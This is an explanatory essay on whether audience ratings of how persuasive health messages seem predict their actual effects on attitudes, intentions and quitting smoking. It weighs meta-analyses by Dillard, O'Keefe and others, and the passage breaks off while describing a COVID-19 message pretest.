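# Do ratings of how persuasive a message seems predict how much it changes minds?

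## Two ways to measure persuasion: asking and testing

Persuasion researchers measure how well a message works in two main ways. They can show it to people and ask how persuasive it seems, which gives its perceived effectiveness, usually an average over several rating questions. They can also test how much it changes people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour, which is its actual effectiveness. People who design health campaigns, particularly anti-smoking campaigns, often choose advertisements by their perceived effectiveness, but communication researchers disagree about how far this can substitute for measuring actual effectiveness.

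Suppose a researcher writes a one-paragraph argument for a higher tax on cigarettes. A hundred people read it and rate how convincing it is from 1 to 5, and their ratings average 4.2. The researcher then recruits several thousand other people and randomly assigns half to read the argument and half to read an unrelated paragraph. Everyone then rates their support for the tax from 0 to 100. Support averages 54 among those who read the argument and 52 among the rest, so the argument raised support by 2 points.

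Both figures can be right, because the 4.2 describes what readers think of a paragraph, while the 2 points are a difference in what people think of a tax. A reader who already favoured the tax may admire the argument but have no room to become more supportive. Another may find the argument mediocre and still become slightly more supportive of the tax.

Measuring actual effectiveness requires a comparison. The 54 is uninformative on its own because nobody knows what those readers would have answered without the argument. One option is to question the same people before and after they read it. This needs fewer people, but other things can also change the second answer, such as a news story or having already answered once. A control group experiences the same events and answers the same questions but doesn't see the message. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, only the message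 or chance can explain a difference between the groups' answers.

Researchers usually give the control group something dull or off the subject. In *Development of the UNC Perceived Message Effectiveness Scale for Youth*, Noar, Gottfredson and colleagues (2023) made control videos for American teenagers that showed black text on a white screen while a narrator read neutral facts about cigarettes or e-cigarettes. In *Incremental criterion validity of message perceptions and effects perceptions*, Baig, Noar and colleagues (2021) analysed a trial in which one group of smokers got warnings about toxic chemicals on their cigarette packs and the control group got requests not to drop litter. The outcomes included intentions to quit and behaviour, such as how often in the past week a smoker had put out a cigarette early or gone without one.

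### Why researchers ask instead of testing

That trial also gives an idea of the money and effort testing takes. It enrolled 719 smokers from the San Francisco Bay Area. For three weeks, each smoker brought eight-day supplies of cigarettes to an office so that staff could label the packs. Each could earn up to $300, so these payments alone could have reached about $216,000. Data collection ran from September 2016 to March 2017. The trial covered only three chemical warnings, and every smoker in the treatment group received all three, so the comparison at the end of the three weeks gives one effect for the set and cannot rank the warnings.

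Ratings can cover many more messages than tests can with the same number of participants. Noar (2018) had 1,148 smokers each rate seven messages online from a library of 76 about the chemicals in cigarette smoke. Each message received roughly 106 ratings, enough to compare the whole library in a single survey. *Reliable, valid and efficient evaluation of media messages*, which sets out a protocol for testing messages, recommends ratings as an efficient way to evaluate large numbers of them. Ratings also don't need a control group, because only people who have seen a message can rate it.

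The smaller the effect, the more people an experiment needs compared with a rating study. If people's support for the cigarette tax has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 25 points, an experiment needs about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect at the conventional threshold of significance. Testing a second argument takes another 2,450 people, though both arguments can share one control group. By contrast, if raters' answers on the 5-point scale have a standard deviation of about 1, a hundred raters are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.2 points either way.

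The other obstacle to testing is time. *Developing the Message Assessment Scale for Tobacco Prevention Campaigns* cites guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that a campaign with enough reach should change attitudes after 12 to 18 months on air and behaviour after 18 to 24. A designer who has to pick an advertisement within a few months cannot wait that long. A short randomised experiment is quicker, but the summary of a US research grant on Grantome still describes randomised trials as exceedingly demanding of time and resources, and gives this as the reason designers fall back on ratings. The PhenX Toolkit's *Perceived Effectiveness of Anti-Tobacco Advertising*, a standard questionnaire open to any researcher, similarly says that ratings can serve as a proxy when researchers cannot track attitudes, beliefs and behaviour over time.

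Researchers ask people how effective a message seems far more often than they test whether it changes behaviour. Francis, Hall and colleagues (2017) reviewed 68 experiments on pictorial warnings for cigarette packs, run in 22 countries between 2000 and 2016. Of these, 60% measured perceived effectiveness, 22% measured intentions to quit, and 6% (four experiments) measured smoking.

### What the raters answer

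Researchers have no standard question for measuring how persuasive a message seems. Davis and colleagues published a six-item scale in 2013, which is now in the PhenX Toolkit and which the US Food and Drug Administration adopted for its youth campaign *The Real Cost*. People rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that an advertisement is convincing, powerful, informative, meaningful, worth remembering and attention-grabbing, and the advertisement's score is the average. The perceived argument strength scale, which *Perceived effectiveness rating scales applied to insomnia help-seeking messages* adapted for middle-aged people in Japan, adds items on whether the message is believable and whether the rater agrees with it.

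Other questions are about how the message would affect somebody else. *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance*, a trial of exercise leaflets, included a question on whether inactive people of the rater's age would be more likely to become active after reading the material. *The doctor knows or the evidence shows*, a study of messages recommending COVID-19 vaccines for children, included questions on whether a doctor's statement would persuade other parents.

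Some researchers don't use rating scales. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived effectiveness of text-based tobacco control messages among Chinese young people*, had 147 people aged 11 to 23 choose the most and the least effective of ten messages. Other researchers have participants rank all the messages or discuss them in a focus group. Choosing and ranking force participants to favor some messages over others, whereas a generous rater can give every advertisement a 5.

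Most recent work on measurement starts by distinguishing two sorts of question. Message perceptions are judgements about whether a message has the qualities that make people take it in and think about it. All six items in the scale of Davis and colleagues are of this sort. Effects perceptions are judgements about how the message affects the rater's behaviour, or the beliefs and motives behind it. The University of North Carolina (UNC) scale for adults consists of three of these. Its first item is "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke", and the other two are about whether smoking now seems unpleasant and whether its health effects are a concern. Each item mentions both smoking and "me". A lifelong non-smoker might well rate an advertisement as powerful and informative even if it doesn't matter to them personally.

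For the teenage version, Noar and colleagues tested nine questions and kept three, on whether an advertisement makes viewers worry about what vaping or smoking will do to them, makes vaping or smoking seem a bad idea, and discourages them from it. They also replaced the usual "agree" and "disagree" with answers from "not at all" to "a great deal", because answers on earlier scales had bunched at the favourable end. This only partly solved the problem, because about a third of the teenagers still gave the top answer to each question and so could not rate a better advertisement higher.

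A small change in what the question asks about can change a message's score. In *Developing Tobacco Risk Communications for Young Adults Susceptible to Dual Use*, a warning that smoking and vaping both raise the risk of heart disease averaged 4.06 for effectiveness against smoking and 3.64 against vaping. The same ratings give a sense of how small a difference such a survey can detect. Two other warnings scored 4.00 and 3.99 against smoking. Each figure has a margin of error of a little over 0.2, so these three warnings are indistinguishable, but a fourth that scored 3.44 is clearly lower.

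### One concept or several?

Whether message perceptions and effects perceptions are different things is partly a question about correlation, and so is most of the later argument over ratings. The correlation coefficient, *r*, shows how closely two measures go together. To compute it, a researcher finds how far above or below the average each person is on each measure, in standard deviations, multiplies each person's two values, and averages the products. If people who are above average on one measure tend to be above average on the other, most of the products are positive and so is *r*. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation.

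In *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies*, Zhao, Toronjo and colleagues (2022) had probation staff rate an online training course. The ratings correlated very closely (0.82) with how acceptable the staff found the course's content, and practically not at all (−0.05) with how prone they were to form strong opinions in general. With a middling correlation such as 0.4, someone one standard deviation above average on one measure will on average be 0.4 standard deviations above average on the other, with a great deal of scatter. The first measure then accounts for 16% of the variation in the second (the square of 0.4). A correlation doesn't show how large a change was, so ratings could correlate perfectly with attitude change in a study where hardly anyone's attitude moved.

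Dillard and Ye (2008), in *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*, studied the structure of these ratings in 155 students and 100 people from the wider community. They found two dimensions, an overall judgement of the message's impact and a set of specific judgements about its attributes, but thought that a single underlying factor might account for both. Because the two correlated so highly, they concluded that practitioners could use either. Baig and colleagues disagree. In their sample the two kinds of perception also correlated very highly, at 0.82, but a model with two factors fitted the answers better than a model with one. They also argue on theoretical grounds that a measure should be as specific as the behaviour it is supposed to predict, which favours questions that name the behaviour and the person. Only outcome data can show whether such questions do predict better.

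The 0.82 correlation is weaker evidence for either side than it may seem, because it compares people. Smokers who gave high answers on one scale tended to give high answers on the other, but this doesn't establish that the two scales would rank advertisements in the same order, which is what someone choosing between advertisements wants to know.

Dillard and Ye also asked whom the raters had in mind, and the answers are a bigger problem for anyone using the scores. Most raters thought of more than one person or group when they judged a message. Whom they thought of varied by rater and by message, and ratings were higher when raters thought of more people or groups. One message could therefore score higher than another only because it brings more kinds of people to mind. When a question says "me", raters at least know whom to consider.

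Measures of perceived effectiveness vary widely even within research on tobacco education campaigns. A 2018 systematic review found 126 of them in 75 studies, which covered 21 countries and more than 61,000 participants. The measures differed in whether they dealt with the message or its effects, which elements of persuasion they covered, whose reaction they asked about, and whether they mentioned behaviour. The same score in two of these studies may therefore mean very different things.

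Definitions of perceived effectiveness vary, as do the questions used to measure it. Zhao and colleagues adopt an older definition, an estimate of how favourably recipients will evaluate a message's persuasive potential. The Japanese insomnia study defines it as the subjective likelihood that the message will have an impact, and the paper on the Message Assessment Scale defines it as the practice of using audience ratings to choose messages. The first two definitions describe different estimates, since someone can correctly predict how recipients will judge a message but be wrong about its impact. The third describes a way of choosing messages rather than an estimate.

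Yzer, LoRusso and Nagler (2015), in *On the Conceptual Ambiguity Surrounding Perceived Message Effectiveness*, had already traced the disorder in the measures to this source. They consider a health message good if it changes what its designers meant it to change, and they say researchers had adopted ratings as a proxy for that ability with remarkably little work on what the ratings are. They accept that some research needs questions about other people, such as a study of how a message might reach patients through those close to them, but hold that a study of effects on the recipient has to include the recipient in the question. They also note that studies that collected ratings of messages about harmful substances had not published how harmful the raters thought the substances were. Without that information, a high score for a warning about a drug may partly reflect the raters' views of the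 drug.

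## The case that ratings are a usable guide

Researchers who defend ratings argue that people who find a message more persuasive also tend to hold the attitudes and intentions its designers wanted, and in some studies go on to change their behaviour. If so, a designer who cannot afford an experiment can still learn something from a questionnaire. This argument doesn't depend on settling exactly what a rating is. The communication researchers Dillard, Cappella, Noar, Davis and Duke have all made versions of it, mostly with data on anti-smoking advertisements.

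### Forty correlations with attitude

Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, noted that researchers had assumed ratings were valid without demonstrating it. They combined the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude across 40 cases.

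That figure includes a correction for unreliable measurement. Someone who answers 4 today might answer 3 tomorrow for no particular reason, and this noise pulls correlations towards zero. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't noise. If both measures have a reliability of 0.8, for example, an observed correlation of 0.33 becomes 0.41. The corrected figure is a better estimate of how closely ratings and attitudes are related, but a designer only has the noisy scores, which will predict attitudes somewhat less well than 0.41 suggests.

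A correlation of 0.41 means that ratings account for about 17% of the variation in attitude. If both measures follow a bell curve and two people are picked at random, the person who gave the higher rating will also have the more favourable attitude about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if ratings and attitudes were unrelated. Dillard, Weber and Vail concluded that ratings are valuable in formative research (developing a campaign before it runs) and wherever actual effectiveness is hard or impossible to measure.

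The weak point is the measure of actual effectiveness. The outcome was attitude, which most studies of this kind measure only once, after the message and in the same sitting as the ratings. That records people's attitudes but not whether the message changed them. Suppose three people's support for a cigarette tax is 20, 50 and 80 both before and after they read an argument for it, and they rate the argument 2, 3 and 4. Ratings and attitudes correlate perfectly, although the argument changed nobody's mind. A control group doesn't solve this, because its members have no ratings to correlate with their attitudes.

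Dillard, Weber and Vail also found signs that the correlation was stronger in some kinds of study than in others. They could not establish which features of a study mattered, because the pattern changed with the type of analysis. A designer therefore has no good way of knowing whether the correlation for a particular audience and topic will be close to 0.41 or much higher or lower. The three researchers called for further studies to corroborate the result and to use a broader range of outcomes.

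### From ratings to quitting

A 2020 meta-analysis of research on tobacco education campaigns examined outcomes closer to the campaigns' goals. It included only longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. Only six studies, run by three research teams, qualified, and all were about advertisements that encourage adult smokers to quit. Ratings had a correlation of 0.256 with intentions to quit and 0.201 with quitting behaviour, so they accounted for about 6.6% of the variation in intentions and 4% in behaviour.

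These shares are small, as one would expect, because whether someone stops smoking depends on how addicted they are, what cigarettes cost and whether the people around them smoke, and a rating of an advertisement captures little of this. Defenders can reasonably say that any link between a minute of survey answers and behaviour weeks or months later is worth knowing about. In some of the six studies, ratings also predicted whether smokers remembered the advertisements, talked about them and believed their claims about smoking. Every study found a link with at least one outcome, but this is weaker evidence than the pooled correlations, because a study that tests several outcomes can easily find a link with one of them.

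In one of the six studies, *Assessing the effectiveness of antismoking television advertisements*, Brennan, Durkin and colleagues (2014) had 231 daily smokers in the Australian state of Victoria each watch one of two advertisements. Both told the story of a real smoker, and neither had aired there. Before and after watching, the smokers rated themselves on a six-step scale from being happy to smoke forever to having set a date to quit within two weeks. This is better than measuring attitude once, because it records change. The researchers telephoned the smokers 5 to 21 days later and reached 208.

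The smokers also answered six rating questions. Three were about the advertisement in general: whether it made them stop and think, made a strong argument for quitting and taught them something new. The other three were about its personal effect: whether it was relevant to them, made them concerned about their smoking and motivated them to try to quit.

About 18% of the smokers moved closer to quitting on the six-step scale, and 26% of those reached by telephone had changed their behaviour. Brennan and colleagues found that a personal rating one standard deviation higher went with 2.57 times the odds of moving closer to quitting and 1.93 times the odds of changing behaviour. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a smoker with an average rating had a 26% chance of changing their behaviour, one whose rating was a standard deviation higher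 would have a chance of about 40%. The general ratings predicted intentions when the researchers analysed them alone, but did not predict behaviour.

Those are fairly strong associations, but several features of the study make them less impressive:

- The definition of behaviour change was generous. An earlier study by Davis and colleagues had found that ratings predicted intentions to quit two weeks later but not attempts to quit. Brennan and colleagues thought that study might have missed a real link, because only around 5% of smokers try to quit in any two weeks. They therefore counted smokers who had tried to cut down, as well as those who had tried to quit.
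- A smoker who has just decided to quit will probably agree that the advertisement "made me feel motivated to try to quit smoking". The rating and the change in intention are then partly the same answer given twice. This is less of a problem for the telephone survey, which asked what smokers had done.
- Nobody went without an advertisement, so some of the 26% might have changed their behaviour anyway. They had another reason to, because the Australian government raised tobacco duty by 25% during the data collection.

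Brennan and colleagues adjusted for the number of days since the tax rise and for whether smokers already planned to quit within a month. The second adjustment matters more to the case for ratings because smokers with such plans gave higher personal ratings (3.9 against 3.4 on average), so the ratings might merely have picked out people who were about to quit. The ratings still predicted behaviour after the adjustment, although a yes-or-no measure of plans cannot capture every difference in how ready people were. The analysis also adjusted for which of the two advertisements each smoker had watched, so the result reflects differences between smokers rather than between the advertisements.

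Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Effectiveness of Antismoking Ads and Association with Quit Attempts Among Smokers*, used a much larger sample and a stricter outcome. They surveyed a nationally representative group of American smokers twice about *Tips From Former Smokers*, a campaign by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In the first survey, the smokers rated one or more of 14 advertisements from the campaign. Those who gave higher ratings were more likely to have tried to quit by the second survey. A conference version of the work, *Determinants and Predictive Validity of Perceived Effectiveness for Antismoking Ads*, covered 7,217 smokers, with a follow-up after four months. It reports an odds ratio of 1.29 for an attempt to quit, after adjustment for earlier attempts and other possible confounders. If a third of smokers would otherwise have tried to quit,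 odds 1.29 times as high would raise that to about 39%.

This is better evidence than the Australian study in two respects. Attempts to quit are closer to the goal than cutting down, and four months is long enough for brief enthusiasm to fade. But smokers with a stronger desire to quit also gave the advertisements higher ratings. The analysis could adjust for the differences between smokers that the survey measured, but researchers couldn't randomly assign people to find an advertisement convincing.

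Researchers now cite these results as a reason to use ratings. *Perceived impact of mass media campaign messages on smoking and mental health* gives the scale's ability to predict later attempts to quit as one reason for using the six-item scale of Davis and colleagues. *Developing Tobacco Risk Communications for Young Adults Susceptible to Dual Use* relies on the meta-analytic evidence about quitting, but its messages were for young adults at risk of both smoking and vaping. The six longitudinal studies were all about getting adult smokers to quit, so they offer much less support for using ratings to choose messages that discourage vaping.

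### Averaging the ratings of each advertisement

Cappella's work with Bigsby and Seitz uses a different design, which lets defenders answer the complaint that ratings mostly reflect the rater. In *Efficiently and Effectively Evaluating Public Service Announcements* (2013), 1,139 smokers each watched four randomly selected anti-smoking advertisements. The researchers averaged the ratings for each advertisement instead of relying on each smoker's own.

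Averaging the ratings matters because some people give everything a high score. If those people are also keener to quit, their ratings will correlate with their intentions even if the advertisements have no effect. An advertisement's average score depends far less on how highly any one viewer tends to rate things, and random selection means that viewers of high-scoring advertisements should not be keener to quit from the start. This method is therefore closer to the problem a message designer faces than correlating each person's rating with their own attitude.

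Bigsby, Cappella and Seitz present their results as further evidence that ratings are useful and that perceived effectiveness influences actual effectiveness. Dillard, Shen and Vail had argued for the same causal direction in *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007). The outcome was still intention to quit, however, which smokers can form in a few minutes and abandon the next day.

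### Why a weak guide might be enough

Ratings can be useful even if they don't predict very well, because a designer with ten draft advertisements has to choose somehow, and the usual alternative is the campaign team's own judgement. Brennan and colleagues regard measured changes in intentions and behaviour as the gold standard, but think designers can use personal ratings with some confidence when they have to compare messages without such data. Other researchers have suggested a more modest use, which is to require a minimum rating before an advertisement airs.

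A calculation shows how much a weak guide could be worth. Suppose the ten drafts would raise the share of smokers who try to quit by 2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point between drafts. A designer who picks at random can expect 2 points. If the drafts' effects follow a bell curve, the best of the ten will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a designer who somehow knew every draft's true effect could expect about 3.5 points. A designer who picks the highest-rated draft can expect to capture a fraction of that gain equal to the correlation between ratings and effects:

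expected gain = correlation × 1.54 × standard deviation of the effects

With a correlation of 0.2, the gain is about 0.3 percentage points, and with a correlation of 0.41 it would be about 0.6. In a country with 30 million smokers, even the smaller gain would mean about 90,000 more people trying to quit, and collecting the ratings would take a survey of perhaps a few hundred people.

The arithmetic is sound, but the formula requires a correlation across drafts, and the meta-analyses' figures of 0.41 and 0.20 are correlations across people. The comparison with random choice may also overstate the value of ratings. If the campaign team's judgement is already somewhat better than chance, only the improvement on that judgement counts. And if the drafts hardly differ in their effects, no method of choosing between them can gain much. But if the ratings turned out to be useless, they would cost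 little more than the survey. They would do real harm only if the worse advertisements tended to get higher ratings, or if designers who could have run an experiment settled for ratings instead.

### The record of the campaigns

Davis and Duke (2018) argue in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns* that the success of such campaigns reinforces the value of ratings in planning them. For instance, the designers of *The Real Cost* used the six-item scale, and evaluators credit the campaign with keeping a substantial number of teenagers from starting to smoke.

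There is good evidence that large anti-smoking campaigns can work. *Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation* links the CDC campaign to about 16.4 million attempts to quit between 2012 and 2018, and to roughly one million people who stayed off cigarettes for at least a year. An average quarter of advertising, at 1,200 gross rating points or about 12 exposures per person, was associated with a rise of 3.9 percentage points in the share of smokers who tried to quit. Earlier evaluations of the campaign had relied on online panels, so Davis, Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of the Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign*, checked those findings against a separate government health survey and also found more attempts to quit where the campaign had advertised more.

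This evidence supports paying for such campaigns, but only weakly supports choosing their advertisements by ratings. The evaluations compare more advertising with less, not high-rated advertisements with low-rated ones. A campaign could succeed because ratings picked out the best drafts, or because nearly any competent advertisement about the harms of smoking works when people see it a dozen times a quarter. Researchers can't tell which without knowing how well the rejected drafts would have done, and they can't learn that from a campaign that airs only its highest-rated advertisements.

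## The case that ratings do not find the better message

A researcher can test whether ratings pick the better of two messages by comparing the messages' ratings with their measured effects. In a 2018 review of 151 pairs of messages, Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, found that the higher-rated message was also the more effective one 58% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and O'Keefe reported that the difference was not statistically significant.

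The evidence on the other side includes correlations, such as the 0.41 between ratings and attitude, that compare people with one another. In 2020 O'Keefe also argued that no such correlation, however high, can show that ratings put messages in the right order.

### The 151 pairs

A pair of messages can test whether ratings find the better one only if researchers collected ratings of both and measured the effect of each separately. Many of the studies that defenders of ratings cite don't meet this condition. In a 2011 study of HIV testing by Davis, Uhrig and colleagues, for example, every participant saw the same three advertisements and the same booklet, so the study couldn't measure the effect of each one separately. Brennan and colleagues showed their Australian smokers one advertisement each, but pooled the two groups in their analysis.

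A pair of messages counts as a hit if the one with the higher average rating also had the larger effect, and as a miss otherwise. This scoring reflects how designers use ratings, since they run whichever message is rated higher. It also counts a rating lead of a tenth of a point as much as a lead of a whole point.

Whether 58% is statistically distinguishable from 50% depends on the calculation. Of 151 pairs, 58% is 87 or 88. If each pair were an independent, fair coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 88 to 63 would occur about 5% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 87 to 64 about 7%, so the result is borderline at the conventional 5% threshold. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 66%.

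But pairs from the same study are not independent. A study of four messages yields six pairs, and each message appears in three of them, so a message that does unusually well by luck affects three results. The pairs also share a topic, a questionnaire and often an audience. An interval that allows for this will be wider. For example, if the pairs came in clusters of four and results within a cluster had a correlation of 0.2, the 151 pairs would provide only as much information as about 94 independent pairs, and the interval would run from roughly 48% to 68%.

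O'Keefe's reading is therefore reasonable, but "not significantly better than chance" is a weaker statement than "no better than chance". The same data are compatible with ratings being right almost two-thirds of the time. Even a true hit rate of 58% would be useful. If ratings and effects both follow a bell curve, that rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25 across messages. For the designer with ten drafts, using ratings that accurate would add about 0.4 percentage points to the share of smokers who try to quit.

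The review's other main result looks worse for ratings. For each study, O'Keefe calculated a rank correlation between the messages' ratings and their effects, which is 1 if both put the messages in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. The average over 35 studies was −0.053, or practically zero.

Ratings could get more than half of the pairs right and still have an average correlation slightly below zero, because studies with many messages contribute many pairs but only one correlation each. For example, ratings might order eight of the ten pairs correctly in a study of five messages, with a rank correlation of 0.8, and pick the better message in only one of three studies that each have two messages. Ratings would then be right in 9 of 13 pairs, or 69%. But a study of two messages can only have a correlation of 1 or −1, so the four correlations would be 0.8, 1, −1 and −1, which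 average −0.05.

Correlations that vary between 1 and −1 also give a very imprecise average. If all 35 studies had compared just two messages, the margin of error would be about 0.33 either way. Studies with more messages would narrow it, but an average of −0.053 is still poor evidence that the true average is zero rather than, say, 0.15. The review does establish that the studies that could have shown ratings to be a good guide to the better message did not.

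### Mixed measures and small contrasts

The *Journal of Communication*, which had published the review, printed three replies later in 2018. In one, Davis and Duke cited the success of real campaigns. In another, Noar, Barker and Yzer objected that the studies of ratings differ too much in their measures and designs, and called for more research on those differences.

An average over good and bad questions can hide how well the good ones work. Suppose half of the 151 pairs came from studies with a well-designed question that was right 66% of the time, and the other half from studies with a useless question that was right 50% of the time. The average would be 58%. Research on tobacco campaigns alone has used 126 different measures, and it would be surprising if all of them worked equally well. Studies also differ in whether the same people rate a message and report their intentions, or one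 sample does the rating and another supplies the outcomes.

Cappella defended ratings more directly, as a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Nobody disputes the efficiency, and reliability is fairly easy to show, since a message only has to get a similar score when researchers repeat the survey. The dispute is about validity. People can answer a question the same way every time, and their answers may still reflect how well made an advertisement is, or how much they like it, rather than its persuasiveness.

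O'Keefe titled the response to these commentaries *Whistling past the graveyard*, an expression for staying cheerful by ignoring a danger. In 2020 O'Keefe wrote that any pretest should have to show it can identify the more effective of several messages. That seems the right standard to apply to the point about measures. The point is a good reason to think that some question might do better than 58%, but it doesn't identify which one, and a designer who uses a particular scale today needs evidence about that scale.

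Another reply is that many of the pairs contrasted messages that hardly differed, so no pretest could have told them apart. Small contrasts are common. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) combined 1,149 studies of 30 choices that message designers face. The median of the 30 average effects was a correlation of about 0.10, equivalent to a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation between the two versions of a message. On a 100-point scale of support for a cigarette tax with a standard deviation of 25, that gap would be 5 points, and half of the choices made less difference than that.

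This helps to explain the 58%, but it offers little reassurance to designers who want to use ratings. They rarely need a survey to tell an excellent advertisement from a hopeless one. They pretest to choose among several competent drafts, which tend to differ only slightly. If ratings only work when the contrast is large, they fail when designers most want them. However, choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal drafts does little harm.

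A comparison from commercial advertising suggests that close contests aren't the whole explanation either. *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles* compared several ways of predicting which of two advertisements would do better. Copy testing, in which consumers respond to advertisements before a company runs them, was right for 59% of the pairs, almost the same as O'Keefe's figure. Scoring the advertisements by how closely they followed a list of persuasion principles was right for 75%. So the advertisements differed in ways that people could detect in advance, and copy tests mostly missed those differences. However, the study judged the advertisements by whether people remembered them the next day, which doesn't show that the advertisements persuaded anyone.

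### Comparing people and comparing messages

In 2020, O'Keefe distinguished two kinds of correlation between perceived and actual effectiveness. An individual-level correlation shows whether people who give higher ratings than other people also score higher on the outcome. A message-level correlation shows whether messages with higher average ratings also have better average outcomes. Researchers had usually not specified which they meant, and the two are easy to confuse. If message A gets higher ratings than message B, and ratings correlate with outcomes across people, it doesn't follow that message A probably works better.

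O'Keefe shows this with invented data on three messages, with four people for each message. Each person has a rating and an outcome score.

| Message | Each person's rating and outcome | Average rating | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 and 48; 62 and 58; 72 and 68; 82 and 78 | 67 | 63 |
| B | 50 and 50; 60 and 60; 70 and 70; 80 and 80 | 65 | 65 |
| C | 48 and 52; 58 and 62; 68 and 72; 78 and 82 | 63 | 67 |

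Ratings and outcomes correlate at 0.96 across the twelve people, but at −1 across the averages for the three messages. Message A has the highest average rating and the worst average outcome, and C has the lowest rating and the best outcome. A designer who relied on the 0.96 correlation and chose the highest-rated message would therefore choose the worst of the three.

The overall average is 65 for both ratings and outcomes. The person with a rating of 82 and an outcome of 78, for example, is 17 points above average on the first and 13 on the second, which gives a product of 17 × 13 = 221. The twelve products add up to 1,468. The squared distances from the average add up to 1,532 for ratings and also for outcomes, so the correlation is 1,468 / 1,532, or 0.96.

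Differences among people who saw the same message contribute +1,500 to that total of 1,468, and differences between the messages' averages contribute −32. The messages barely affect the total because their averages differ by only 2 points from one to the next, while people who saw the same message differ by up to 30. Real data tend to show the same pattern. Smokers vary enormously in how they feel about quitting, but the average effects of two competent advertisements may be very close.

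O'Keefe also argues more generally that a correlation contains no information about averages, since adding 10 to everyone's outcome score, or doubling it, leaves the correlation unchanged. A designer needs to know the average outcome for each message. Better questions or longer follow-ups don't solve this problem. Even in the study of *Tips From Former Smokers*, the link between ratings and quit attempts was measured across people rather than messages.

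The mistake resembles the ecological fallacy, known to social scientists since the 1950s, in which someone infers what individuals are like from data about groups. Here researchers use data about individuals to infer what groups are like, namely the audiences of different messages. O'Keefe had made the same mistake in the 2018 review, which said that a strong correlation, computed over the combined data for two messages, would be a sign that ratings could be used to identify the better one. In 2020 O'Keefe quoted that passage as a particularly clear example of the faulty reasoning.

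The logic is correct, and it removes a large part of the published support for choosing messages by ratings. Neither the 0.41 for attitudes nor the 0.26 for intentions to quit can substitute for a correlation across messages. But O'Keefe also calls correlations across people irrelevant, which is harder to accept. In the example, people who give A and C the same rating end up 8 points apart on the outcome, so C must do something that the ratings don't measure. It might include the number of a telephone quitline, which raters don't find impressive but some smokers use. If judging a message persuasive really causes change, as Dillard, Shen and Vail argued, and if messages have little effect except by seeming persuasive, the correlation across people gives some reason to expect one across messages. Both conditions need evidence beyond the correlation across people, which might arise simply because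 smokers who are already close to quitting like anti-smoking advertisements more.

Researchers who use ratings now often acknowledge the problem. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, a study that used a five-point scale to rate advertisements in a Facebook format, describes O'Keefe's distinction but defends ratings. Its main reason is a randomised trial of vaping prevention advertisements in which higher initial ratings were associated with lower susceptibility to vaping later. The trial is evidence against O'Keefe's argument to the extent that it compares advertisements, but not if it compares viewers who liked the advertisements more with viewers who liked them less.

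### Four advertisements out of a hundred

The main attempt by defenders of ratings to avoid comparing people is Bigsby, Cappella and Seitz's *Efficiently and Effectively Evaluating Public Service Announcements*. Each smoker watched four advertisements drawn at random from a set of 100, and the researchers added up the average ratings of those four. Smokers with higher totals had stronger intentions to quit.

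O'Keefe objects that this design cannot show whether the higher-rated advertisements had larger effects. The smokers reported their intentions only once, after all four advertisements, so the study did not measure each one's effect separately.

The objection is right about the ranking. With 1,139 smokers, each advertisement had only about 46 viewers, so even a statistical attempt to separate the effects of the 100 advertisements would give very rough estimates. But the study is more informative than O'Keefe allows. Because the draw was random, smokers who happened to get four highly rated advertisements should have been no keener to quit afterwards than smokers who got four poorly rated ones, unless the ratings had something to do with the advertisements' effects. They were keener, which suggests that sets of higher-rated advertisements do work somewhat better. (Some personal enthusiasm could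 still get into the totals, since each smoker's own rating is part of the averages, but it makes up only about one part in 46.)

The study can't show how often the higher-rated of two advertisements is the better one, which is what a designer would most like to know. A sample of 1,139 is large enough to detect quite a weak relationship, so the result could be positive and statistically significant whether ratings were right in 55% of pairs or 70%.

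### Testing intentions instead of asking for ratings

If ratings are a doubtful guide, designers need an affordable alternative. O'Keefe proposes running a small randomised experiment to compare the drafts' effects on attitudes or intentions, rather than asking people which draft seems more persuasive.

This only helps if the draft that changes intentions more also changes behaviour more. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) examined 317 studies of 22 ways messages can vary, and compared the effects on different outcomes within the same study. The relative effectiveness of the messages was very similar whether the outcome was attitude, intention or behaviour. Effects on intentions were an especially good guide to effects on behaviour.

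People often fail to do what they intend, but a designer can still use intentions to compare drafts without predicting what any one person will do. If half the people who intend to quit never try, and that share is the same for both drafts, the draft that produces more intentions will still produce more attempts. The finding also helps the defenders of ratings a little, because the study by Bigsby, Cappella and Seitz measured only intentions, which was one of its weaknesses.

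The drawback is that an experiment needs many more people than a rating survey. If two drafts differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, about the typical contrast that O'Keefe and Hoeken found, an experiment needs around 390 people for each draft to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing ten drafts would take about 3,900 people, though that is still far cheaper than following smokers for months.

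Researchers can combine the methods by using ratings to cut a long list to a few messages and then testing those in an experiment. Pink, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, did this early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They began with 56 messages of two to four sentences that urged Americans to stay at home, 31 from research on persuasion and 25 from suggestions by members of the public. In two pretests with 1,596 people, each person rated ten messages on a scale from 1 to 9.

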